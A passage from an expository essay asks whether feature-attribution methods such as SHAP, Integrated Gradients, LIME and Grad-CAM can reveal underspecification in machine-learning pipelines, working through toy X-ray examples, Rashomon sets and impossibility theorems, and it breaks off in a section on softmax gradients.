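# Can Explainable AI Methods Reveal That a Model Is Underspecified?

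## What underspecification is and what an attribution computes

Explainable AI methods try to show why a machine-learning model, a program that has learned its rule from examples, gave a particular output. The most widely used are feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a blood-test result) by how much it contributed to the output. For images, software usually draws these scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Underspecification is a weakness in training in which the same procedure, run twice, can produce two models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in real use.

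One way to look for underspecification is to explain several models from one pipeline and see whether the explanations differ. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate-cancer prediction, lists this among existing proposals. If two models with the same score rely on different features, and attributions show which features a model relies on, then attributions should reveal the difference before anyone deploys either model. Whether this can work depends on what a pipeline leaves undetermined and what an attribution computes.

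### Underspecified pipelines and structural failures

A training pipeline takes in labelled examples and picks one function from a very large class, such as all the functions that a neural network of a given design can compute. Developers then test it on held-out data, which are examples from the same source not used in training. Held-out accuracy, the share of these examples that the model gets right, is the usual evidence that a model is good. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They write $\mathcal{F}$ for the whole class and $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the near-equal predictors within it.

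Having many good predictors is a problem only when members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on other data, because a pipeline that selects on held-out performance alone will return an arbitrary one of them. The choice often depends on the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details of training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) includes differing behavior on other data in its definition of underspecification, which is how most people now use the word.

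Models other than neural networks can also be underspecified. One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days $D$ for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that rate. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But with $D = 5$ the epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and with $D = 10$ it peaks at about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues show fitted pairs whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on the value of $D$ it started from.

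The same thing can happen with input features, and a toy case is worth setting up because it makes the later arguments checkable. Suppose a model must tell sick patients ($y = 1$) from healthy ones ($y = -1$), in equal numbers, from two facts about a chest X-ray. One is whether the lung shows a shadow ($x_1$). The other is whether the image carries the mark of a portable scanner that the intensive-care ward happens to own ($x_2$). Both take the value 1 for yes and $-1$ for no. In the training data every sick patient has the shadow and the mark, and no healthy patient has either. A linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then has the squared error

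$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2,$$

which depends only on the sum of the weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Here it moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap $w_1 - w_2$ stays forever at the value the random seed gave it. A run that starts with a gap of 1 ends at the weights $(1, 0)$, a model that reads the lung. A run that starts with a gap of $-1$ ends at $(0, 1)$, a model that reads the scanner. Both make no errors at all on held-out data from the same hospital.

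At a hospital where one scanner serves every patient, the lung model works as before, but the scanner model gives every patient the same answer. This kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. The scanner mark is a spurious cue, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with the task.

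Spurious cues also cause a second kind of failure that is easy to confuse with underspecification. If the shadow in the toy case were missing from a tenth of the sick patients while the scanner mark still matched every label, the only best weights would be $(0, 1)$, and every seed would end there. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. A model that used the right evidence would score worse on held-out data than one that used the wrong cue. Their real example is a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink does improve held-out accuracy. In use, though, the model would help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the ink.

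Retraining separates the two. If the failure is structural, two identically trained models should show the same defect; if the pipeline is underspecified, they can differ. The remedies also diverge. A structural failure calls for different data or a different training objective. In an underspecified pipeline a good model may already sit in $\mathcal{F}^*$, at no cost in accuracy, and the difficulty is getting the pipeline to return it. (Real pipelines can presumably suffer from both at once, with some reliance on a cue in every model and a further amount that varies with the seed.)

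Held-out accuracy will not identify the good model, so developers have to check behaviour directly. A stress test does this using inputs that developers chose or altered for the purpose. It may compare accuracy across subgroups of patients, or measure accuracy on data shifted in a known way, such as pixelated images or scans from a new camera. It may also change one thing in an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and check whether the output changes when it should not. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-scale models, changing only small details such as the seed, and the copies' performance varied much more on stress tests than on held-out data.

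### The Rashomon set

The underlying observation predates deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression with five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three possible equations, in which only one variable appears more than once. It is hard to say which equation is better, because they differ on which variables matter. Decision trees behaved the same way: removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new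 random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) admits realising only after finishing the large study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

For Breiman this was an argument against reading the workings of nature off a well-fitting model. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, puts the implication, data modellers would not be able to determine which model generated the data. The formal object came later. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici, defines the Rashomon set as

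$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon\},$$

where $L$ is the loss (the penalty for error), $Z$ is a random example with its label, $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model. The reference might be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses. More often it is the best model in the class, as in Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, and that is the usual meaning of the term.

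The Rashomon set can contain models that a pipeline would never return, though people often confuse it with the set of models the pipeline does return. In the original X-ray case, the Rashomon set contains every pair of weights that sums to 1, including absurd ones like $(100, -99)$. But a pipeline that starts both weights very close to zero also starts with a gap very close to zero, so it returns something near $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ every time. A large Rashomon set therefore allows for underspecification but doesn't prove it. Someone about to deploy a model needs to know which members of the set the pipeline can reach.

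*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally intractable. Researchers instead sample the set by changing the seed or some other small detail, retraining, and keeping the models whose held-out accuracy is close enough. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a conservative indicator because it explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

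D'Amour argues that underspecification has become worse as models have improved. The improvements came from searching ever larger classes of function, which turned out to contain many more ways of predicting well than expected. Even a function that predicts almost perfectly may therefore not resemble the process that produced the data.

Saying that the good models differ can mean several things. Apicella and colleagues distinguish how many near-optimal models there are, whether those models disagree about individual cases, and whether models that agree about a case rely on different evidence. These three quantities did not rise and fall together in pools of 100 retrained networks. The X-ray models are an extreme example because they agree on every held-out patient but share no evidence. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports work by Brunet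 and colleagues in which underspecified pipelines produced many differing explanations, and disagreement between predictions did not reliably indicate this. The best reason to look at explanations is that they might reveal a difference that no comparison of held-out predictions can.

### How the attribution methods work

The evidence a model uses is the set of input features that would change its output if they were changed in a stated way. The choice of change accounts for most of the differences between attribution methods. One can alter a pixel slightly, set it to black, or replace it with a value from another image, and a model may respond to one of these changes and ignore the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and defines importance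 through choices of this kind. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for some class and $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $d$ features.

The simplest attribution is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan and colleagues, used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. Close to a given input, a network behaves roughly like a linear function, and the score of a feature is the size of its coefficient in that function:

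$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The gradient measures the response to an infinitely small change. It doesn't measure the response to a large one, which matters because networks often saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

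Their own method, Integrated Gradients, repairs this by adding up gradients along the whole way from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore $\tfrac12$, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The baseline stands for absence, so a feature counts as missing when it is at its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline, or for text an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of all zeros. A drawback of the black baseline is that a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero, whatever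 the model does with it, because its distance from the baseline is zero.

The choice of baseline can change the whole attribution. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, only the second feature changes, so it receives all the credit, $(0, 1)$. Both calculations are correct, and the model and prediction are the same in each.

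SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, comes from game theory. It treats features as players who join a team one at a time and asks how much the output changes when each one arrives. The order of arrival affects the answer, so the method averages over all orders. Writing $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ for the set of all features, the result is the Shapley value

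$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before feature $i$. Computing the attribution exactly takes about $2^d$ evaluations, so software estimates it from a sample of feature sets.

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation, the model's average output over realistic inputs that share the known values. Because this is hard to estimate, they approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which means filling in the missing features with values from unrelated examples. Sarpong and Commey call the two versions conditional and interventional. The two are equal when features are independent but can differ greatly when features are correlated,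 as in the X-ray case.

For a sick patient, $x = (1, 1)$, and the model $(0, 1)$, which reads only the scanner mark, interventional SHAP replaces a missing mark with a random one, whose average is 0, and returns the scores $(0, 1)$. For the lung model it returns $(1, 0)$, so in both cases the scores match the weights. Conditional SHAP takes into account that the lung shadow and the scanner mark always occur together, so knowing either feature fixes the output at 1. Whichever feature is added first gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, and averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The result is the same for the lung model and every other member of the Rashomon set. Interventional SHAP distinguishes the models only because it evaluates them on combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a shadow without a mark. Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the region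 of realistic inputs, where a neural network's behaviour can be erratic. According to the survey, researchers still disagree about which version to prefer. At least in this toy case, staying on the manifold removes the information needed to detect underspecification.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of an input, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. In text, the parts are words, and removing one means deleting it. In images, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and removing one means greying it out. LIME keeps only a limited number of parts so that a person can read the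 result. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an attribution of this form cannot show some kinds of evidence. For example, the presence or absence of particular patches will not explain why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Zeiler and Fergus, used a cruder method called occlusion, which moves a grey square across the image and records the classifier's output. A region's score is the fall in output when the square covers it, so grey stands for missing input. Because the square covers one place at a time, the method can overlook evidence when other evidence in the image can replace it. If a model computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both features equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero.

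Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for much of the last decade, passes the image through layers of feature maps, grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the maps $A^k$ of the last such layer and gives each a weight, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

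$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, which software stretches to the size of the image. Grad-CAM removes nothing from the input and does not define what it means for a feature to be missing. Its map shows only locations, so two models that rely on the same lesion, one on its colour and the other on its outline, could produce the same map.

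On the linear X-ray models, most of these methods give the same answer, the weights themselves. They disagree because of saturation, interaction and correlation, which are common in real networks. Comparing one model's LIME scores with another model's SHAP scores is therefore risky. Sarpong and Commey argue that when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and is weak evidence about the model. A comparison between models has to use the same method, baseline and way of removing features for each.

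### Three questions

People use attributions to answer at least three questions, which the literature does not always distinguish: whether a given model relies on cue X, whether two accurate models use different evidence, and whether the pipeline is underspecified.

Attributions were designed to answer questions about a single function, such as whether a model relies on cue X. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% held-out accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME had exposed a real defect, but the defect came from the data and not from the random seed. The classifier was a support vector machine, whose training problem has essentially one solution, so retraining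 it on the same posts would have changed nothing. A successful explanation of this kind is good evidence that attributions can find spurious cues, but not yet that they can find underspecification.

Attributions can mislead in two ways. An attribution gives false reassurance when it misses a reliance, or a difference between models, that exists. It gives a false alarm when it shows one that does not exist. The conditional SHAP scores from the X-ray case do both. They assign the scanner half the credit in a model that does not use it, which is a false alarm about reliance. They are also identical for a lung model and a scanner model, which is false reassurance about the difference.

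Two models' attributions can differ even when the models behave identically. LIME and sampled SHAP values contain random noise, so two explanations of the same model will differ slightly, and a difference between models is meaningful only if it is larger than this noise. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that two networks with different internal weights can compute exactly the same function, and that some methods which pass scores backwards through the layers, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, may still give them different attributions. Apicella and colleagues treat low agreement between attributions as evidence that models associate a prediction with different features, but do not draw causal conclusions about the models' internal mechanisms.

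Underspecification is a property of the set of models a pipeline can return, so a single explanation of one model cannot show whether the pipeline is underspecified, however accurate the explanation is. The two versions of the X-ray case illustrate this. When the scanner mark is the better predictor, every run ends at the weights $(0, 1)$. When shadow and mark always coincide, a run with an unlucky seed also ends at $(0, 1)$. These are the same function, so any method that depends only on the function and applies the same settings to the same input will explain them identically. Yet the first model came from a structural failure that retraining will not fix, and the second from an underspecified pipeline in which the next seed might have given a sound model. Reassuring explanations are limited in the same way, since scores of $(1, 0)$ show that this model relies on the lung but not what the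 pipeline will return when someone retrains it.

A positive answer therefore requires several models from the same pipeline, all with near-equal held-out accuracy. The rarer the models that differ from the rest, the more runs are needed. If one seed in ten leads to a scanner model, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and thirty runs about 4% of the time. Finding no difference among a few models is therefore only weak evidence against underspecification, although finding one can be enough to establish it.

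It also needs explanations whose scores differ when reliance on the evidence differs and are equal when reliance is equal. This is the hardest condition to check. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that reliably distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model, or either of them from the side effects of altering the input. There are also proofs that this condition cannot be guaranteed for some questions and some classes of model.

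The difference also has to matter in use. If the portable scanner continues to be used only for sick patients, the scanner model will do no harm, however different its scores look. For stress tests, D'Amour and colleagues ask whether the variation between models is large, whether held-out accuracy fails to predict it, and whether it is systematic in a way that matters for the application. The same checks make sense for explanations. A shift of credit between two neighbouring pixels would probably fail them, but a shift from the lung to the scanner mark would pass if someone confirmed that changing the mark changes the output.

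## What mathematics says attributions can and cannot distinguish

### Two models that agree on every realistic input

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training data, with the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each occurring half the time. Model $f$ outputs $x_1$ and model $g$ outputs $x_2$. This simplifies the X-ray case, with $x_1$ as the lung shadow and $x_2$ as the scanner mark. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used $f$ and these data in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue about how SHAP should fill in missing features. Adding $g$ makes their example a test of whether SHAP can tell two models apart.

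The calculation is the same as for the X-ray models, except that the average output is now $\tfrac12$ instead of 0, so the attributions at the input $(1,1)$ sum to $\tfrac12$. Interventional SHAP returns $(0.5, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 0.5)$ for $g$, while conditional SHAP returns $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both.

The conditional result holds beyond this example. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditional SHAP gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data, because it never evaluates them anywhere else. The same is true of any other method that runs the model only on realistic inputs, including the compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which sets features by intervention but stays on the data manifold. Here the manifold consists of two points, and $f$ and $g$ agree on both.

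Interventional SHAP does evaluate the models where they differ, but it doesn't always register the difference. Take any model that outputs 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, and write $a$ for its output at $(1,0)$ and $b$ for its output at $(0,1)$. Its interventional scores at $(1,1)$ work out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac14(1 + a - b), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac14(1 - a + b).$$

The scores depend only on $a - b$, so they cannot distinguish a model in which $a$ and $b$ are both low from one in which both are high by the same amount. For example, a model that outputs 1 only when both features are present gets the same scores as one that outputs 1 when either is present.

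| | $f$: reads $x_1$ | $g$: reads $x_2$ | needs both | needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at $(1,0)$, never seen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at $(0,1)$, never seen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional SHAP at $(1,1)$ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Conditional SHAP at $(1,1)$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

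The models in the last two columns also get identical scores at $(0,0)$, so explaining every patient in the hospital would not distinguish them. The version of SHAP that was supposed to help therefore gives false reassurance, because the models disagree about a patient who has the shadow but went through a different scanner. One model calls that patient healthy and the other calls them sick.

The formula also gives a model with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$ the scores $(1, -0.5)$, as if the scanner mark counted against disease, although the model is right about every patient in the data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider two features whose values always coincide and a class of functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Changing such a function away from the diagonal can produce the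 required SHAP values without changing any prediction on the data.

### Whether unrealistic inputs should count

Attributions can reveal underspecification among models that agree on all realistic inputs only if they reflect the models' off-manifold behaviour, which may never matter in use. Researchers have debated, for other reasons, whether attributions should reflect this behaviour, and their arguments help to narrow the choice.

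Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP by separating a real attribute from the number that a program receives. The shadow and the scanner mark may always appear together in the hospital, but an engineer can enter one without the other, and the output depends only on the numbers entered. On this view, the natural experiment is to set one input and draw the rest from their usual distribution. Conditional SHAP fails a basic check because it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this in a linear model of diabetes progression, where conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that had no effect on the output.

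Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a problem with estimating conditional SHAP directly from the training data. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact measurements, any one measurement identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, however the model uses it. Smoothing the data (treating nearby values as equal) helps, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst chooses.

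Frye and colleagues argue against interventional SHAP because a network may behave erratically on the inputs it splices together. They show spliced handwritten digits that no one would recognise as digits. To measure the effect on explanations, they generated synthetic data with 20 features that normally move together, plus outliers in which the first five features broke the pattern. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest scores. Interventional SHAP was wrong for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and conditional SHAP did far better. This test weakens the case for interventional SHAP a little less than those error rates suggest, because it judged explanations by whether they identified why the data point was unusual. The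 interventional scores may still correctly describe how the forest responds to the spliced inputs.

In a second experiment, more directly relevant to comparing models, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The interventional score for sex fell to zero after fine-tuning, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. Frye and colleagues see a hidden bias in this, because the second network can recover sex from correlated features and treats nearly everyone as before. But the interventional score also correctly reflects that editing the sex field no longer changes the output. Which description matters depends on whether the correlations will hold where the model is used.

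Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-scoring features to the average. Predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed interventional scores, because some of those following conditional scores changed features that the model barely used. The researchers then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 relevant genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

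Looking for underspecification is a "true to the model" task because it means finding differences between models that predict equally well. Frye and colleagues give a further reason why conditional SHAP is a poor tool for this. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, $v(S)$ approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the known features, which does not depend on the model. They checked this by training a separate random forest to predict drug use from each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The gain in accuracy from each feature matched the conditional SHAP scores of a single forest trained on all ten. So the better the models in a Rashomon set predict, the more their conditional scores describe the data they share.

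That settles which version to use, but not whether a difference found off the manifold is worth acting on. The idea of a single data manifold is probably too coarse for this question. The input $(1,0)$ is off-manifold at the hospital that supplied the training data, but it describes a common patient at the hospital across town. A distribution shift makes some unrealistic inputs realistic, while others, such as spliced digits, stay unrealistic under any shift a developer would plan for. Interventional SHAP averages over both kinds of input and reports one number per feature, so someone has to look at which altered inputs produced a gap between two models' scores to know whether the gap matters.

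### One score for opposite behaviour

The problems so far all come from correlated features, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values remain limited even when features are independent and the two versions of SHAP coincide, unless the model is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Its example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so only the last feature added changes it. Each feature is last equally often, so all get equal shares. At the input $(10, 0.1)$, a two-feature model of this kind outputs 1 and each feature scores 0.5, even though raising the first feature by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output and raising the second by 1 adds 10.

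Even a single feature is enough to go wrong. Compare

$$f(t) = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

at $t = 1$, with $t = 0$ as the baseline. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that change, and with one feature there is nothing to share, so both get an attribution of exactly 1. Yet $f$ has slope 1 at $t = 1$, and $g$ has slope $3 - 4t = -1$. If $t$ were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, a small raise would help the applicant under $f$ and hurt them under $g$. The attribution correctly reports how far the output moved on the way from the baseline. It has no bearing on what happens next.

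The converse failure is as easy to construct. Let $h(t) = t$ for $t \ge \tfrac12$, and let it continue with slope 9 below $\tfrac12$, so that $h(0) = -4$. The functions $f$ and $h$ are identical near $t = 1$, but the attribution of $h$ is $1 - (-4) = 5$. For any question about behaviour near the input, comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the functions differ.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist for practically any question about local behaviour. Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Let $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j$ be the score of feature $j$, where the baseline $\mu$ is either a single input or a distribution of inputs. When $\mu$ is a distribution, the starting point for completeness is the model's average output over $\mu$. A method is linear if, whenever a model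 is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does interventional SHAP.

Two assumptions concern the setting. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about. It nearly always does, since a black image, for example, is far from any photograph. Second, the richness assumption requires the class of models to include functions that behave in any chosen way near $x_j$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size with common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent such functions exactly.

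For any behaviour near $x_j$ and any number $\phi$, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with that behaviour and a score of $\phi$. They let the model depend on feature $j$ alone, so linearity and completeness reduce the score to $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}f_j(X_j)$. They then give $f_j$ the chosen behaviour near $x_j$ and tilt it elsewhere until its average over the baseline makes the score equal $\phi$. The function $h$ above is this construction with the tilt set to 9. Since the behaviour and the score can be chosen separately, comparing two models' scores cannot show whether they behave alike near $x_j$.

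To say what this means for a user, they borrow the language of medical tests. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models with one behaviour near $x$, such as ignoring a watermark, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those with another, such as responding to it. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule $\mathbf{h}$ that turns it into a probability of declaring the model to be in $\mathcal{F}_1$. Specificity and sensitivity are the rule's guaranteed success rates on the two groups:

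$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - \mathbf{h}(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}\mathbf{h}(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

The theorem is that $\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$ for every rule. The construction gives one model from each group with the same attribution $\phi$, so the rule must treat them alike. If it declares $\mathcal{F}_1$ with probability $p$, it is right about the model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ with probability $p$ and about the other with probability $1 - p$, and these add up to 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution would give the same total.

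### What happened with trained networks

A proof that bad models exist does not show that training ever produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a small calculation and a large experiment. In the calculation, models have the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$, the input $x = 1$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square $\tfrac34$. The attribution is then $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so they have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 4, which happens for about 31% of models. Their general result is that the sign is wrong for more than a quarter of models.

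They trained ten networks from different seeds on each of five small tabular datasets and three image datasets. Average test accuracy ranged from 80% on credit approvals and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to 100% on the origin of wines. (One dataset, on the age of abalone, has numerical answers instead of classes.) For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. This showed them whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, which matters to someone seeking a different decision, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They counted it as unusually sensitive if it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to recover these true answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs, and plotted the rate of correct detections against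 the rate of false ones.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature at its minimum, though often neither was much better than chance. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. Results were similar whether the features varied by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range, so the failure wasn't confined to tiny changes.

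The tabular results seem to me more informative for practice, because their features are things people ask about. The image test changed single pixels, while the software estimated SHAP by blocking out groups of them. People don't use saliency maps to learn about one pixel, and a map could fail this test and still locate a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested each network separately, treating the ten seeds as repetitions, and did not compare the networks' attributions with each other.

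### How far the theorems reach

The theorem is a worst-case result. It takes the lowest success rate over all models with a given behaviour, so a single pair of models can make a rule fail even if it works for every other model. Training doesn't choose at random from all the functions a network could represent, and the functions it produces may be much better behaved. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the attribution alone. Attributions could still be usually right for a particular pipeline, but someone would have to establish that by other means, such as running the model on many altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

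The result also does not cover some methods and models. Linear models do not meet the richness assumption, and for them the scores do recover the weights, which is why interventional SHAP worked in the original X-ray case. LIME and SmoothGrad are not complete and linear in the required sense. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one. They also show that the plain gradient can tell whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, a task at which SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. For $f$ and $g$ above, the gradients are correctly $1$ and $-1$.

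How small is small enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which cannot be determined from the gradient at one point. Günther and colleagues analyze what a user can rule out about a model from its prediction and explanation at one input, knowing only the class of functions it belongs to. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other data. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, since a function can have any slope at a point and then immediately bend back. They become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change. Similarly, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if their depth has a known limit.

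Explaining more inputs does not help in the unrestricted classes. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, because a flexible function can satisfy each one on a tiny region of input space. This result also concerns only what explanations can rule out with certainty. It leaves open whether many explanations could make some behaviours improbable, which is closer to how people use average SHAP values.

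Comparing two models' attributions supports only one firm inference. Exact SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores depend only on the function, the input and the settings, so if two models' scores differ for the same input and settings, the models must differ somewhere among the inputs that the method evaluated. This inference adds little, because two networks trained from different seeds almost never compute exactly the same function. The scores do not show whether the difference lies near the patient in question, near the baseline, or among spliced inputs that would never occur in a hospital.

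### Gradients that change while the predictions stay the same

For gradients of a classifier, even that inference can fail. A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

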